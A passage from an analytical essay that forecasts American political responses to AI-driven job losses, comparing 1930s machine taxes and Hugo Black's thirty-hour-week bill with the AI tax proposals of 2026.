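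These counts are poor evidence of what AI did, because a firm cutting staff after a bad year may prefer to tell investors it has become more efficient. They are more useful for predicting what people will come to believe. In the 1930s manufacturers paid for publicity to persuade Americans that machines did not destroy jobs, whereas employers now announce that AI has replaced their staff, and Amodei warns of mass unemployment.

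### What Americans think about AI

Garekar reports the results of a February 2026 poll of Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Only 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 19 per cent expected it to improve the economy. Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

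AI ranked outside the top 20 issues of concern in a survey by Blue Rose, the pollster David Shor's firm, though as of January 2026 it was rising faster than any other issue. The 1939 Gallup question is a reason not to rely too heavily on this ranking. Someone who thinks her daughter lost a job because of AI may well answer "the economy" or "the cost of living", and she would then be counted with people who blame tariffs.

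### Hall's two-point threshold

Hall's May 2026 essay in Free Systems is the most specific forecast of when anger over AI will turn into politics. It distinguishes anxiety from backlash, a word he too reserves for concrete, punitive demands. He gave three reasons for thinking that America had only the anxiety. First, voters did not rank AI high. Second, politicians were not offering anything radical. The work-related bills among the state AI bills he compiled from the previous three years mostly limited employee monitoring and automated decisions about hiring and firing. Third, the parties agreed only on vague questions, and Democrats wanted more intervention than Republicans did on specific ones.

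He attributed all this to the economy, since few voters had yet visibly lost their jobs to AI. He predicted that the real backlash would begin "if and when" unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and there was a clear public story that AI was to blame.

Hall based the two-point figure on research on elections. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Losing two points of the vote would have turned Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat, so Hall reasoned that a two-point rise in unemployment would get politicians' full attention. He called the number "obviously arbitrary" and pointed out that the estimates come from ordinary recessions, in which output falls along with jobs, whereas AI might raise output while it removes jobs.

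Hall expected the anger to spread well beyond those who lose work. He cited research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg suggesting that people judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. An accountant with a secure job may vote differently because two former classmates have lost theirs.

This arithmetic is uncertain. Trump won Pennsylvania, the state that decided the 2024 election, by 1.7 points. Moving one point of the vote from one party to the other changes the margin by two, so on Hall's own estimates a one-point rise in unemployment could have reversed the result. The estimates also measure how much voters punish the party that holds the White House, which voters can do without forming any view about AI. Norpoth also concluded from the 1932 survey that the Depression swayed votes much less than historians assume. If he is right, even very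 high unemployment has a limited effect on votes when people don't hold the government responsible for it.

### The threshold against events

Within weeks of Hall's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren was calling for higher taxes on data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Unemployment had not risen by two points and had fallen slightly since the summer. The table lists these events alongside earlier ones.

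| Event | Unemployment at the time (%) | Change beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Senate opens hearings on unemployment, December 1928 | 4.4 (year average) | Up 0.3 points on 1927 |
| House hearing on Wagner's bills, June 1930 | 8.9 (year average) | Up 5.7 points on 1929 |
| Kennedy proposes retraining, May 1961 | 7.1 | Up 2.1 points in two years |
| Johnson signs the automation commission into law, August 1964 | About 5 | Down about 2 points since 1961 |
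| Sanders proposes his AI tax, June 2026 | About 4.2 | Down since late 2025 |
| Local votes on data centres, November 2026 | 4.0 | Down since the summer |

A 50 per cent tax on AI companies is a concrete and punitive demand by Hall's definition, and it came without the rise in unemployment that his threshold requires. So the early stages of a backlash do not require his threshold to be met. Hearings and proposals also came in 1928, when unemployment was low.

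Hall could fairly reply that one senator's bill is not a mass movement. He had also noted in May that calls for a halt to data centres were growing, and he leaned towards thinking that residents objected more to a large building nearby than to AI. The November campaigns were largely about electricity bills, water and pollution, so they are of little use for forecasting a backlash over jobs. The other half of his prediction, that a two-point rise blamed on AI would bring a serious backlash, remains untested. It may hold for the later stages, such as a vote in the House or Senate.

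### How soon blame would follow a rise in unemployment

In official monthly figures, American unemployment has risen by two points or more in each of the twelve recessions since 1948, or about once every six or seven years. The chance that such a rise will begin in any given year is therefore roughly 15 per cent, before accounting for AI. Hall reports that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute did not expect AI to raise unemployment much. Their forecasts stayed around 5 per cent, and even if AI progressed rapidly they expected 6 per cent in 2030, exactly two points above the November 2026 rate.

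Technology got much of the blame in the recession of 1960-61, but that was unusual. In most other recessions Americans had a more obvious culprit, such as the oil price in 1974, Japanese imports in 1982, the banks in 2008 or a virus in 2020. The next recession would be different because employers and AI companies have already linked job losses to AI. If no other cause stands out, AI would more likely than not get much of the blame.

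Blame could also grow without a recession. A graduate who gives up looking for work drops out of the unemployment figures. The economists in the same survey expected rapid AI progress to reduce the share of adults in the labour force more than it raised unemployment. In October 2025 analysts at Goldman Sachs warned of "jobless growth", in which output rises while hiring stays flat. Americans took up the phrase "technological unemployment" under the same conditions in the late 1920s, so a forecaster should watch output and payrolls together.

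*Time*'s report on automation appeared about ten months after the recession of 1960-61 began, and Green testified eight months after the crash of 1929. Both times, people were already saying that machines were taking jobs. They are saying the same about AI now, and news travels faster. A reasonable estimate is that AI will be widely blamed six months after a sustained rise in unemployment begins, though a war or a banking crisis could delay or prevent this.

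## Forecasting taxes on machines and on AI

People who blame machines for unemployment may want to tax employers who replace workers with machinery. Such a tax is meant to discourage the replacement and raise money for those who lose their jobs. Americans called for a machine tax through ten years of high unemployment, but Congress never passed one. In 2026, with unemployment close to 4 per cent, members of Congress proposed at least seven plans to tax AI companies or data centres more heavily. To judge whether any of these will pass, a forecaster needs to know why the earlier proposals failed and which of those reasons still hold.

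### The machine tax movement

Woirol describes a loosely organised movement with wide popular appeal, which grew over the decade from letters in local newspapers into proposals for federal law. Private citizens also sent Congress their own plans. Early in 1935, Philip Ickler of Portland, Oregon, submitted one to the senators considering the bill that became the Social Security Act. He told them that he represented only himself, but also that he had millions of working men behind him. In the hearing record, his plan directly follows the *Statement of Nathan Cronheim*, in which a spokesman for Philadelphia architects, engineers and chemists rejected the bill as inadequate.

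Ickler argued that the owners of machines that took people's jobs should pay to support the unemployed and the old, just as drivers had paid for the highways through licence fees and petrol taxes. The owner of a machine would pay $1 for every $100 of its price when new, and smaller sums each year until it went out of use. The tax would apply even to a $10 device. Ickler expected little evasion because almost every machine had a serial number. Workers would also contribute 50 cents a week to each of two funds, so that the benefits would not look like charity. He did not want to "drive the machine out of existence", and his tax was too small to do so, since the owner of a $1,000 machine would have paid $10 in the first year.

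His revenue estimate was far too high. He expected $2.5 billion a year from an average tax of $5 per machine, which would take 500 million machines, or about four for every American. At $1 per $100, a $5 tax implies a $500 machine, so 500 million of them would have cost $250 billion, more than three times what the country produced in 1935.

Congress did nearly the opposite of what Ickler wanted and paid for the new benefits with taxes on payrolls. An employer could then cut his tax bill by replacing workers with machines. George Lucas of the Publishers Association had predicted in March 1934 that a proposed tax for unemployment insurance would "hasten mechanization of all processes" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project). His logic on this point was sound, although he was a businessman arguing against a tax on business.

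A forecaster counting federal proposals should leave out the claim that Massachusetts congressman William Connery wanted to tax tractors and other machines, unless someone can find the bill.

### Senator O'Mahoney's labour differential tax

By 1940 Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, a Wyoming Democrat, had introduced a bill for a "labour differential tax" on all products. According to *Men and Machines* (1940), a digest of American coverage in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age, each company would pay tax on its gross income minus what it spent on wages and materials. Employers who made "more than average" use of machines would pay more, and those who used "more than average" manpower would benefit.

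Bruckart wrote in *Labor Displacing Machinery Would Be Taxed Under New Bill*, a column from Washington, that the benefit would be a tax credit. O'Mahoney presented the bill as a way to help private industry. He told the Senate that experience had shown government could not provide the jobs the country needed, so the tax system should reward companies that did.

Suppose two shoe factories have the same sales and buy the same amount of leather, but one does much of the work by hand. The 10 per cent rate below is assumed to keep the sums easy, and the credit is the average of the two factories' tax bills.

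| | Hand-work factory | Machine factory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Materials | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Wages | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Taxable amount | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Tax at 10 per cent | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Credit | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Result | Receives $15,000 | Pays $15,000 |

The tax also affects whether a factory replaces one more worker. Suppose the hand-work factory can replace a man earning $1,500 a year with a machine that costs $1,300 a year to own. Without the tax, it saves $200. With the tax, it loses the $1,500 wage deduction and can't deduct the machine, which is neither a wage nor a material. Its taxable amount rises by $1,500, so at 10 per cent its tax rises by $150 and the saving falls to $50. At a tax rate of *t*, replacing the worker pays only if the machine costs less than (1 − *t*) times the wage. A 10 per cent tax would therefore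 stop employers from installing machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers, but not machines that do the job at half the cost.

A more serious defect is that the formula taxes more than machines. Economists use the term capital's share for what a company has left after paying for wages and materials. It covers rent, interest and profit as well as wear on machines. Of the machine factory's $450,000, perhaps $150,000 is wear on equipment, $100,000 the rent of the site, $50,000 interest and $150,000 profit. A hotel on an expensive street corner would pay tax on the value of its land, even if it had never replaced a maid with a machine. A mill would pay tax on looms that had displaced nobody since 1905. A farmer who paid himself no wage would even pay tax on his own labour.

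Bruckart missed this and objected instead that officials would have to decide which machines saved labour, a "superhuman task". He joked that he might owe tax on his typewriter. Ickler's plan did need a list of machines, but the formula needs only three totals from a company's accounts. Anyone who wants to tax the replacement of workers must still either define the machines, which invites constant disputes, or tax everything that isn't labour or materials, which falls on many companies that have replaced nobody.

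The bill did not become law. Bruckart thought Congress would never pass it and called it about as silly as any he had seen. George Norris of Nebraska, one of the Senate's best-known progressives, feared it would be a "stop sign" against progress and leave people little reason to invent. *Time* mocked O'Mahoney, who was also chairing hearings on technology that spring, as a man frightened of better machinery.

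### Why machine taxes failed

Woirol gives several reasons for the failure. Professional economists did not support the idea. Opponents kept accusing its supporters of being against progress, as Norris and *Time* did. Supporters offered few details of how a tax would work. Finally, Keynesian economics, which attributed unemployment to too little spending, was gaining influence in the United States. On that view, a government should spend more or cut taxes in a slump, and a new tax on business would make the slump worse.

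The first two obstacles existed throughout the decade, so they help explain why Congress passed no machine tax even in 1933, when a quarter of workers were unemployed and an activist president had large majorities, but they don't explain why the proposals faded so quickly after 1940. The wartime fall in unemployment fits that timing better. The war also seemed to show that spending could create jobs, which made machines an even less convincing explanation for the slump.

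The movement also lacked an organisation with votes and money. William Green had asked Congress for shorter hours instead of a tax on machines. Letters to newspapers could show that an idea was popular, but not who would punish a senator for ignoring it.

### The AI taxes proposed in 2026

*Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describe most of the plans that members of Congress put forward in 2026. Brian Schatz's draft is known through *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), which relays a report by Axios.

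| Sponsor | What the plan would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Brian Schatz | Tax the revenue of AI companies | Draft, March |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | Tax the energy that data centres use | Magazine article, May |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Take half the stock of large AI companies | Bill, June |
| Sen. Mark Warner | End a tax break on data-centre equipment | Bill, July |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | End several data-centre tax breaks and tax operators' receipts | Draft, August |
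| Rep. Greg Casar | Tax tokens or AI revenue at a rate that rises with unemployment | Bill, August |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill, August |

Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House, 2026), is the closest to a machine tax. Three Democrats introduced it on 6 August, and it went to two committees that day. It is partly a token tax, which is a tax on the units of text or data that an AI model processes, or on their sale. An AI company would owe the higher of 2 per cent of the value of its tokens and 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies. Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent and increase as unemployment rises above that level.

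The two rates make this mainly a revenue tax, because 2 per cent of the value of the tokens exceeds 3 per cent of revenue only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. For a company that sells $10 billion of AI services and values its tokens at the price customers pay, the tax would be $300 million calculated on revenue and at most $200 million calculated on tokens.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants for jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In The American Prospect, Casar proposed responding to the threat of Depression-level unemployment with mass job creation inspired by the New Deal. His sums are more realistic than Ickler's, but the tax would still not fund a job for everyone who might need one. Each $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion at the starting rate, enough for 50,000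 jobs costing $60,000 a year each. A one-point rise in unemployment puts about 1.7 million people out of work, and jobs for all of them would cost around $100 billion a year. AI revenue would presumably be much larger by the time AI had displaced that many people, and the tax rate would be higher, but the shortfall is large.

The bill has the same problem of definition as Ickler's plan. AI companies already count tokens to bill customers, as Casar points out, so the tax is easy to collect from a company that sells access to its own model. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without buying tokens. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that the company running the model would then pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. A tax inspector would have to establish why the company had installed the software,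 and Bruckart's typewriter joke would apply to that task.

Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take ownership instead of a share of each year's receipts. A company would issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue 100 million more, leaving its existing owners with half of the company. A public fund would hold the shares and could pay out about 5 per cent of its value each year, as cash to Americans or as services. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and send representatives to the companies' boards.

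The bill defines AI companies much more broadly than the few laboratories usually named in news reports, covering any firm with more than $200 million a year in receipts from data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. That would seem to include chipmakers and the big cloud companies, which would first have to split off their AI businesses. The tax does not depend on whether a company has put anyone out of work. Its stated justification is that companies built AI from the books, songs and code of the whole public. The tax is a backlash measure, but it is more a demand for ownership than a continuation of the machine tax.

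Congress has many more options. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper, lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general reforms that would also reach AI. Only the four automation taxes, which include a robot tax and a tax on layoffs, would fall on employers for replacing people, as the machine taxers wanted. Most of the others would fall on the companies that supply the technology.

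One reason for this shift is that the AI laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lose money and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali, who points this out, adds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if AI eliminated many jobs, the government would also lose much of its revenue. Supporters of a machine tax in the 1930s could not make that argument nearly as strongly, because the government then got a far smaller share of its revenue from wages.

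### Support and opposition in 2026

Polls suggest that a majority would support such a tax. Ramzanali cites one in which 64 per cent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another, 69 per cent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations "that replace workers with AI" to help workers. Neither is a poll of all American adults, and the second came from a campaigning group and its question paired the tax with an appealing use for the money. Woirol found similar "widespread popular appeal" in the 1930s, but it did not persuade Congress.

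The 2026 plans are more detailed than the old ones. Casar's and Sanders's bills specify rates, thresholds and the agencies that would run them. But Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that proposals around the world were extremely vague. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, asked, "What counts as one robot?" Even a precise bill can depend on a term that a company can redefine to avoid the tax, for instance by changing how much text counts as one token.

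Businesses are also less united than in the 1930s, when manufacturers paid for publicity defending machines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that the inequality he expects from AI would justify "a more robust tax policy", and warned billionaires that if they don't support a good version they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Bill Gates wants taxes on tokens and robots. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, offered to pay a tax of, for example, 10 per cent on token charges, which he compared with the roughly 10 per cent employers pay in payroll taxes.

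That comparison holds only if the AI costs as much as the worker. Suppose a firm replaces an employee earning $60,000 a year with $6,000 of tokens a year. The payroll tax at Weinberg's 10 per cent was $6,000, but the token tax would be $600. O'Mahoney's formula at 10 per cent would have charged close to $6,000, because it taxed the wage no longer paid, not the price of the machine. A tax on the price of machines therefore raises the least from cheap machines, which displace the most workers.

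Support from wealthy technology companies makes a mild tax more likely and a harsh one less likely, because executives who endorse a tax in principle can also lobby over its rate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they backed the specific plans.

Opponents of AI taxes in Congress have updated the old charge that people who want to tax machines are against progress. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who helps to lead the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if America taxes AI "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", meaning to China. *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, June 2026) quotes one Republican exception, Josh Hawley of Missouri, who called the effort to tax AI companies "not bad", but reports little momentum behind any AI bills. Norris's fear that inventors would stop inventing is hard to prove, whereas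 Rounds can point to a rival country with its own AI companies. Voters who worry about both China and their jobs may find Rounds's argument more persuasive.

Opponents of AI taxes are also trying to block them before any state passes one. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has drafted an act to prohibit state taxes that disadvantage AI, as the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* explains.

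### What economists say about taxing robots and AI

Woirol attributes the movement's failure partly to a lack of support from economists, which is only partly the case today. Economists disagree about whether the tax system already favours machines. Gates thinks that it "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". The Tax Foundation, a centre-right think tank, replies that a firm can deduct all of a worker's pay but cannot always do the same with equipment. The Tax Foundation is right about the corporate income tax, which often treats wages at least as favourably as machines. Gates is right about payroll tax, because an employer owes 7.65 per cent on most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000, and owes nothing similar on software. Someone who wants the tax system to treat workers and machines equally could therefore propose cutting payroll taxes without taxing AI.

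Even if the tax system were neutral, there might be a case for a small robot tax. The standard view in economics is that governments should redistribute through taxes on income and spending rather than tax the tools firms use, because taxing tools reduces what the country produces. This assumes that the government can aim income and spending taxes precisely, but an income tax can't distinguish a welder who competes with robots from a nurse on the same pay.

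In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), the MIT economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning studied how heavily robots should be taxed. If robots reduce the wages of low-paid workers more than those of the well paid, a robot tax narrows the gap directly, and the income tax has to redistribute less. A very small tax reduces output very little, because it deters only firms that barely preferred the robot, but the loss grows faster than the tax. The best rate is therefore above zero but low. Using evidence on how industrial robots had affected American wages, Costinot and Werning put it between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. They also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

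The 2 and 3 per cent rates in Casar's bill are inside that range, but this is a coincidence, and the study gives the bill little support. The study's result depends on robots hurting low-paid workers most. AI threatens programmers and accountants as well as call-centre workers, and if it mainly lowers the pay of people above the middle, the same argument supports little or no tax.

Other economists would tax AI differently or tax something else. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect AI to reduce the demand for labour, so the main burden of taxation has to move elsewhere. They distinguish final services from productive capital. A chatbot subscription bought for amusement would be a final service, while an AI system that helps an engineering firm design bridges would be productive capital. Casar's tax would apply to both the subscription and the engineering system.

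Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution think a special AI tax would "do far less than its supporters hope" and prefer broader taxes on capital. The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy also wants heavier taxes on capital gains. These taxes are closer to O'Mahoney's base than to Ickler's and, like O'Mahoney's, have the advantage that nobody has to define a machine.

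In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) extended a leading economic model of automation and found that any policy Congress fixes in advance is too fragile, because it depends on one guess about whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. The sliding rate in Casar's bill partly addresses this problem. But the rate follows total unemployment, so the tax would also rise in a recession that AI companies did not cause, such as one caused by a banking crisis. Schatz's second measure similarly triggers an automatic government response once unemployment has been above 5.5 per cent for two consecutive quarters.

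### How likely an AI tax is, and how soon

Ickler presented his plan more than five years after the crash of October 1929, and O'Mahoney introduced his bill more than ten years after it. The AI tax bills of 2026 came without a crash. Woirol argues that machine taxes come back because Americans have grown used to an active government and know that taxes are one of its tools. He was writing about the 2010s, but this also helps explain the 2026 bills, whose supporters did not need to spend ten years writing to newspapers to show Congress that such a tax is possible.

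This speed is weak evidence about later stages, because any one member can introduce a bill. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists one action on Sanders's bill, its referral to the Finance Committee on 18 June, and no votes. Casar's bill had only been referred to committee when he introduced it. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so both sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

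The 1930s suggest that a machine tax is very hard to enact even in terrible economic conditions. The automation scare of the 1960s led to a commission and retraining but no machine tax. Two episodes are too few for a base rate, but both suggest that the odds are low. Economists are more divided today, the bills are better drafted and some of the industry is willing to pay, all of which should raise the odds somewhat. The Senate can also pass a tax by simple majority as part of a budget bill, while most other legislation needs 60 votes. But nearly all the sponsors belong to one party, and Donald Trump can veto any bill until January 2029.

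As a starting estimate, a federal tax on tokens, AI revenue or AI companies' stock has about a one in thirty chance of becoming law by the end of 2028 if unemployment stays low. If unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI, the chance is perhaps one in ten. In either case, a committee hearing on such a tax is much more likely than passage, especially if Democrats control the committee.

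Lawmakers are more likely to end tax breaks for data centres than to pass a new tax on AI. Ending the breaks would not require them to define a token, and the idea has support outside the left. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote in August that "nixing all the subsidies" was the obvious place to start, though the Tax Foundation warned that Warner's and Wyden's plans could drive investment overseas. States granted many of the exemptions themselves and lose the revenue, so they have reason to act and can do so without Congress. At least one state will more likely than not cut its exemption by the end of 2028. It could do so in a single legislative session, even if unemployment does not rise.

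## Forecasting shorter working weeks, public jobs and jobless benefits

Congress never came close to taxing machines, but a limit on working hours got much further. In April 1933 the Senate voted to stop factories and mines that sold across state lines from employing anyone for more than thirty hours a week. The aim was work-sharing, or cutting each worker's hours to spread the available work over more people. The bill died in the House, although a weaker limit became law five years later. In the meantime Congress paid for millions of public jobs and set up unemployment benefits. These measures are the best guide to what Congress would do first if AI put many people out of work.

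### Hugo Black's thirty-hour bill

Senator Hugo Black, an Alabama Democrat, introduced the thirty-hour week bill in December 1932. William Green's labor federation drafted it, according to *Thirty-Hour Week*, although Green had told Congress in June 1930 that unions wanted shorter hours without a law. Unemployment had more than doubled between those dates. Today's unions may also ask for more if unemployment rises sharply.

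President Herbert Hoover had already tried voluntary work-sharing. Kidd's *Black Thirty-Hour Bill* describes the Share-the-Work movement he set up in September 1932 to persuade companies to shorten hours. Some critics thought it only spread the hardship among more workers, while others thought it would work only if the government made it compulsory. Some economists had recommended a shorter week in the 1920s to offset job losses from technology, and the Technocrats' claims gave the idea new force. But most supporters in 1932 saw it mainly as an emergency measure against the slump.

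Congress had no accepted power to set factory hours, so Black's bill instead banned interstate and foreign shipment of anything made in a workplace where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. A Massachusetts shoe factory with a 48-hour week could have sold its shoes within the state but not shipped them to New York. Newman's *Fair Labor Standards Act (1938)* explains that in 1918 the Supreme Court had struck down a similar ban on goods made by children. Black told the Senate that judges should interpret laws in the light of present conditions. Stamm's *30 Hour Bill Legalizes Stagger System* (1933), an attack on the bill in a Trotskyist newspaper, noted that the ban would last only two years.

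The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 30 on 6 April 1933, four months after Black introduced it and about a month after Franklin Roosevelt took office. The Poverty Bay Herald in New Zealand reported in *Five-Day Week Bill* (1933) that the Senate refused to reconsider on 17 April. Observers expected the House to pass the bill too, according to The Day's *That time America almost had a 30-hour work week*.

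### How many jobs a shorter week creates

Black hoped that the bill would create six million jobs. Such claims assume that an industry's output and each worker's hourly output stay the same, so the industry needs the same total hours. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 30 then requires 40/30, or about 1.33, workers for each one now employed, which means one new job for every three existing ones.

At that rate, six million new jobs would have required 18 million people already working 40 hours. Factories and mines, the main workplaces under the bill, employed only about 8 million in 1933, and the average factory week had fallen to about 38 hours. The same calculation with those figures gives slightly more than 2 million jobs, and less than 4 million even with the 44-hour week of 1929. To reach six million, the limit would have had to cover shops, offices and railways as well.

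Even 2 million jobs might not have appeared, depending on who paid for them. Suppose a factory has 300 workers earning 50 cents an hour.

| | Before | 30 hours, same hourly pay | 30 hours, same weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per worker | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Workers | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Hourly pay | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| Weekly pay | $20 | $15 | $20 |
| Factory's weekly payroll | $6,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |

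If hourly pay stays the same, the 300 existing workers lose a quarter of their wages to fund the new jobs, and total payroll is unchanged. Black argued that a shorter week would help the economy by spreading purchasing power, but in this case spending would rise only if the newly hired workers spent more of that money than the existing workers would have.

If weekly pay stays the same, the factory's hourly labour costs rise by a third. If wages make up 40 per cent of the price of its goods and it passes on the full increase, the price rises by about 13 per cent. If sales then fall by 13 per cent, the factory needs 10,400 hours of work a week instead of 12,000, and it employs 347 people. That is 47 new jobs, fewer than half of the hundred in the simple calculation. If the factory cut its total hours by a quarter, there would be no new jobs. It might do so by buying machines, since some that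 were not worth buying when labour cost 50 cents an hour would be worth buying at 67 cents. A thirty-hour law at full weekly pay could therefore speed up the replacement of workers by machines, the problem it was meant to relieve.

Skill shortages reduce the number further. Suppose 30 of the 300 workers are toolmakers and the others can't work without them. The factory needs 40 toolmakers on the shorter week but can find only four more. It then has 85 per cent of its earlier toolmaking hours, so it can make only 85 per cent as many goods and employ only 340 people.

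Shorter shifts also create fewer new jobs if workers are less tired and produce more per hour. With 10 per cent more output per hour, the factory would need about 364 workers on six-hour shifts instead of 400. The higher output per hour would, however, help the employer pay for the shorter week.

### Frances Perkins's objections

Roosevelt's Secretary of Labor, Frances Perkins, explained her dislike of the bill years later in an oral history held by Columbia University. The bill set an absolute limit of thirty hours but had no minimum wage and no method of setting a just wage. She warned Roosevelt that the most vulnerable workers would suffer "very bad exploitation" and that unions would revolt, because building workers who had spent years raising their rates would not accept thirty hours' pay. The second column of the table shows the problem, since nothing in the bill stopped an employer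 from cutting weekly pay from $20 to $15.

She also objected that the bill treated all industries alike, although some run continuously and others depend on nature. Dairies have to milk their cows when they come in from the pasture, and in one speech she pointed out that nobody had yet invented "a six hour cow". Remote dairies also had few unemployed people nearby to fill extra shifts, at least in normal times.

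Roosevelt agreed with Perkins and told her to try to talk Black out of the bill. She visited Black three times but failed because he believed the president was on his side. In Columbia University's transcript, she recalled that the bill "had great standing in the Senate" and that she had a wage and hour law ready as a substitute.

In late April 1933, The Harvard Crimson's *Labor's Black Death* described Perkins differently, as doing her best to push her "pet labor project" through the House. Her later account and the Crimson's are consistent if she was publicly backing an amended bill. Kidd reports that after the Senate vote she drew up a version with minimum wages as well as maximum hours. Her later account probably describes her objections accurately but makes her sound more opposed to shorter hours than she was.

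### How the Recovery Act absorbed the bill

Business leaders attacked Perkins's version too. In April Roosevelt set up a planning group, which business and unions lobbied hard. Trade associations wanted permission to regulate their own industries, and unions wanted a guaranteed right to bargain collectively. The National Industrial Recovery Act gave both groups part of what they wanted and added public works. The Senate passed it by 58 to 24 on 9 June, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 73rd Congress*. Roosevelt signed it on 16 June, ten weeks after the Senate vote on Black's bill.

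Under the Act, industries drew up the NRA codes, which set rules on hours, wages and output. Some codes also limited new machinery. Within two years more than 500 were in force. Most allowed a 40-hour week and set minimum wages between 12 and 70 cents an hour, according to *Troubled passage* (Samuel, 2000). While the codes were being drafted, Roosevelt asked employers to sign a temporary agreement to a working week of 35 to 40 hours and a minimum wage of $12 to $15 a week. Employers signed more than 2.3 million of these agreements, covering 16.3 million employees, according to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*.

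This is a clear case of absorption, in which a milder government programme replaces a radical demand and takes away its support. Perkins recalled that she persuaded Black to stop pressing for his bill by arguing that the codes would deal with long hours. Most industries ended up with a forty-hour limit instead of the thirty-hour limit he had wanted.

Some historians credit the bill with more than that. Leon Keyserling, a lawyer who had worked on the New Deal, wrote in 1958 that the "desire to get rid of the Black bill" led the administration to draw up the Recovery Act. Benjamin Hunnicutt quotes him in *Work Without End*, in a passage Sandwichman quoted on a mailing list, and adds that other Roosevelt advisers made the same point. Keyserling was writing 25 years later, and a government facing 25 per cent unemployment would surely have produced some kind of recovery law anyway. But according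 to The Day, Roosevelt did use the threat of a thirty-hour week to get concessions from industry. A forecaster should therefore record what a failed bill led to, as well as how far it got.

### The bill's return in 1935

The codes did not end mass unemployment, and Black tried again. The Judiciary Committee sent his new bill to the Senate floor, but Warren Austin, a Vermont Republican, submitted a critical minority report in *Thirty-Hour Work Week* (Austin, 1935).

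The new version dealt with some of Perkins's objections. The Secretary of Labor could permit particular employees to work longer if an industry had special conditions. An employer could not reduce daily, weekly or monthly pay until the workers' elected representatives had a chance to discuss it with him, but this protection was weak because he could cut pay afterwards. The bill also went further than the old one. It would have barred firms that broke the limit from selling to the federal government or borrowing from it, and required every NRA code to adopt a thirty-hour week.

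Austin collected testimony from economists and businessmen. Gus Dyer of Vanderbilt University calculated that keeping weekly pay the same would add a third to a small factory's wage costs, the same increase as in the table. Wallace Donham, the dean of Harvard's business school, predicted that higher costs would raise prices, reduce buying and increase unemployment. Neil Carothers of Lehigh University warned that halving a 44-hour week would destroy the American standard of living, that halving it again would end civilisation, and that thirty hours would have "the same starvation tendency". His argument was poor because it assumed that everyone was already at work. In 1935 a fifth of the labour force was idle, so new workers could have made up the lost hours.

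The most useful testimony came from M. H. Reymond, an industrial engineer who said that he represented only himself. He argued that some businesses would close if hourly wages rose enough to keep weekly pay the same, and that otherwise the bill would place the whole burden of relief on workers who still had jobs. Black's supporters never solved this problem, and the main option they left unused was a government subsidy for shorter hours.

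On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Recovery Act, which ended its codes. On 12 August Senator Bennett Clark of Missouri proposed replacing the text of another bill, S. 3055, with the thirty-hour bill. The Senate rejected this by 61 votes to 23, according to Voteview.

The share of senators voting yes fell from 64 per cent in 1933 to 27 per cent in 1935, but the two votes were on different questions. The first was on whether to pass a two-year emergency measure. The second was on whether to discard a different bill, which set labour standards for government contractors and became law in 1936. A senator who liked both ideas could have voted no to protect the contractors' bill, and one who hated both could have voted yes to sink it. By 1935 the Supreme Court had also just shown how it would treat federal rules on hours, unemployment was five points lower, and the 1934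 election had changed the Senate's membership. Support probably fell, but these votes can't show by how much.

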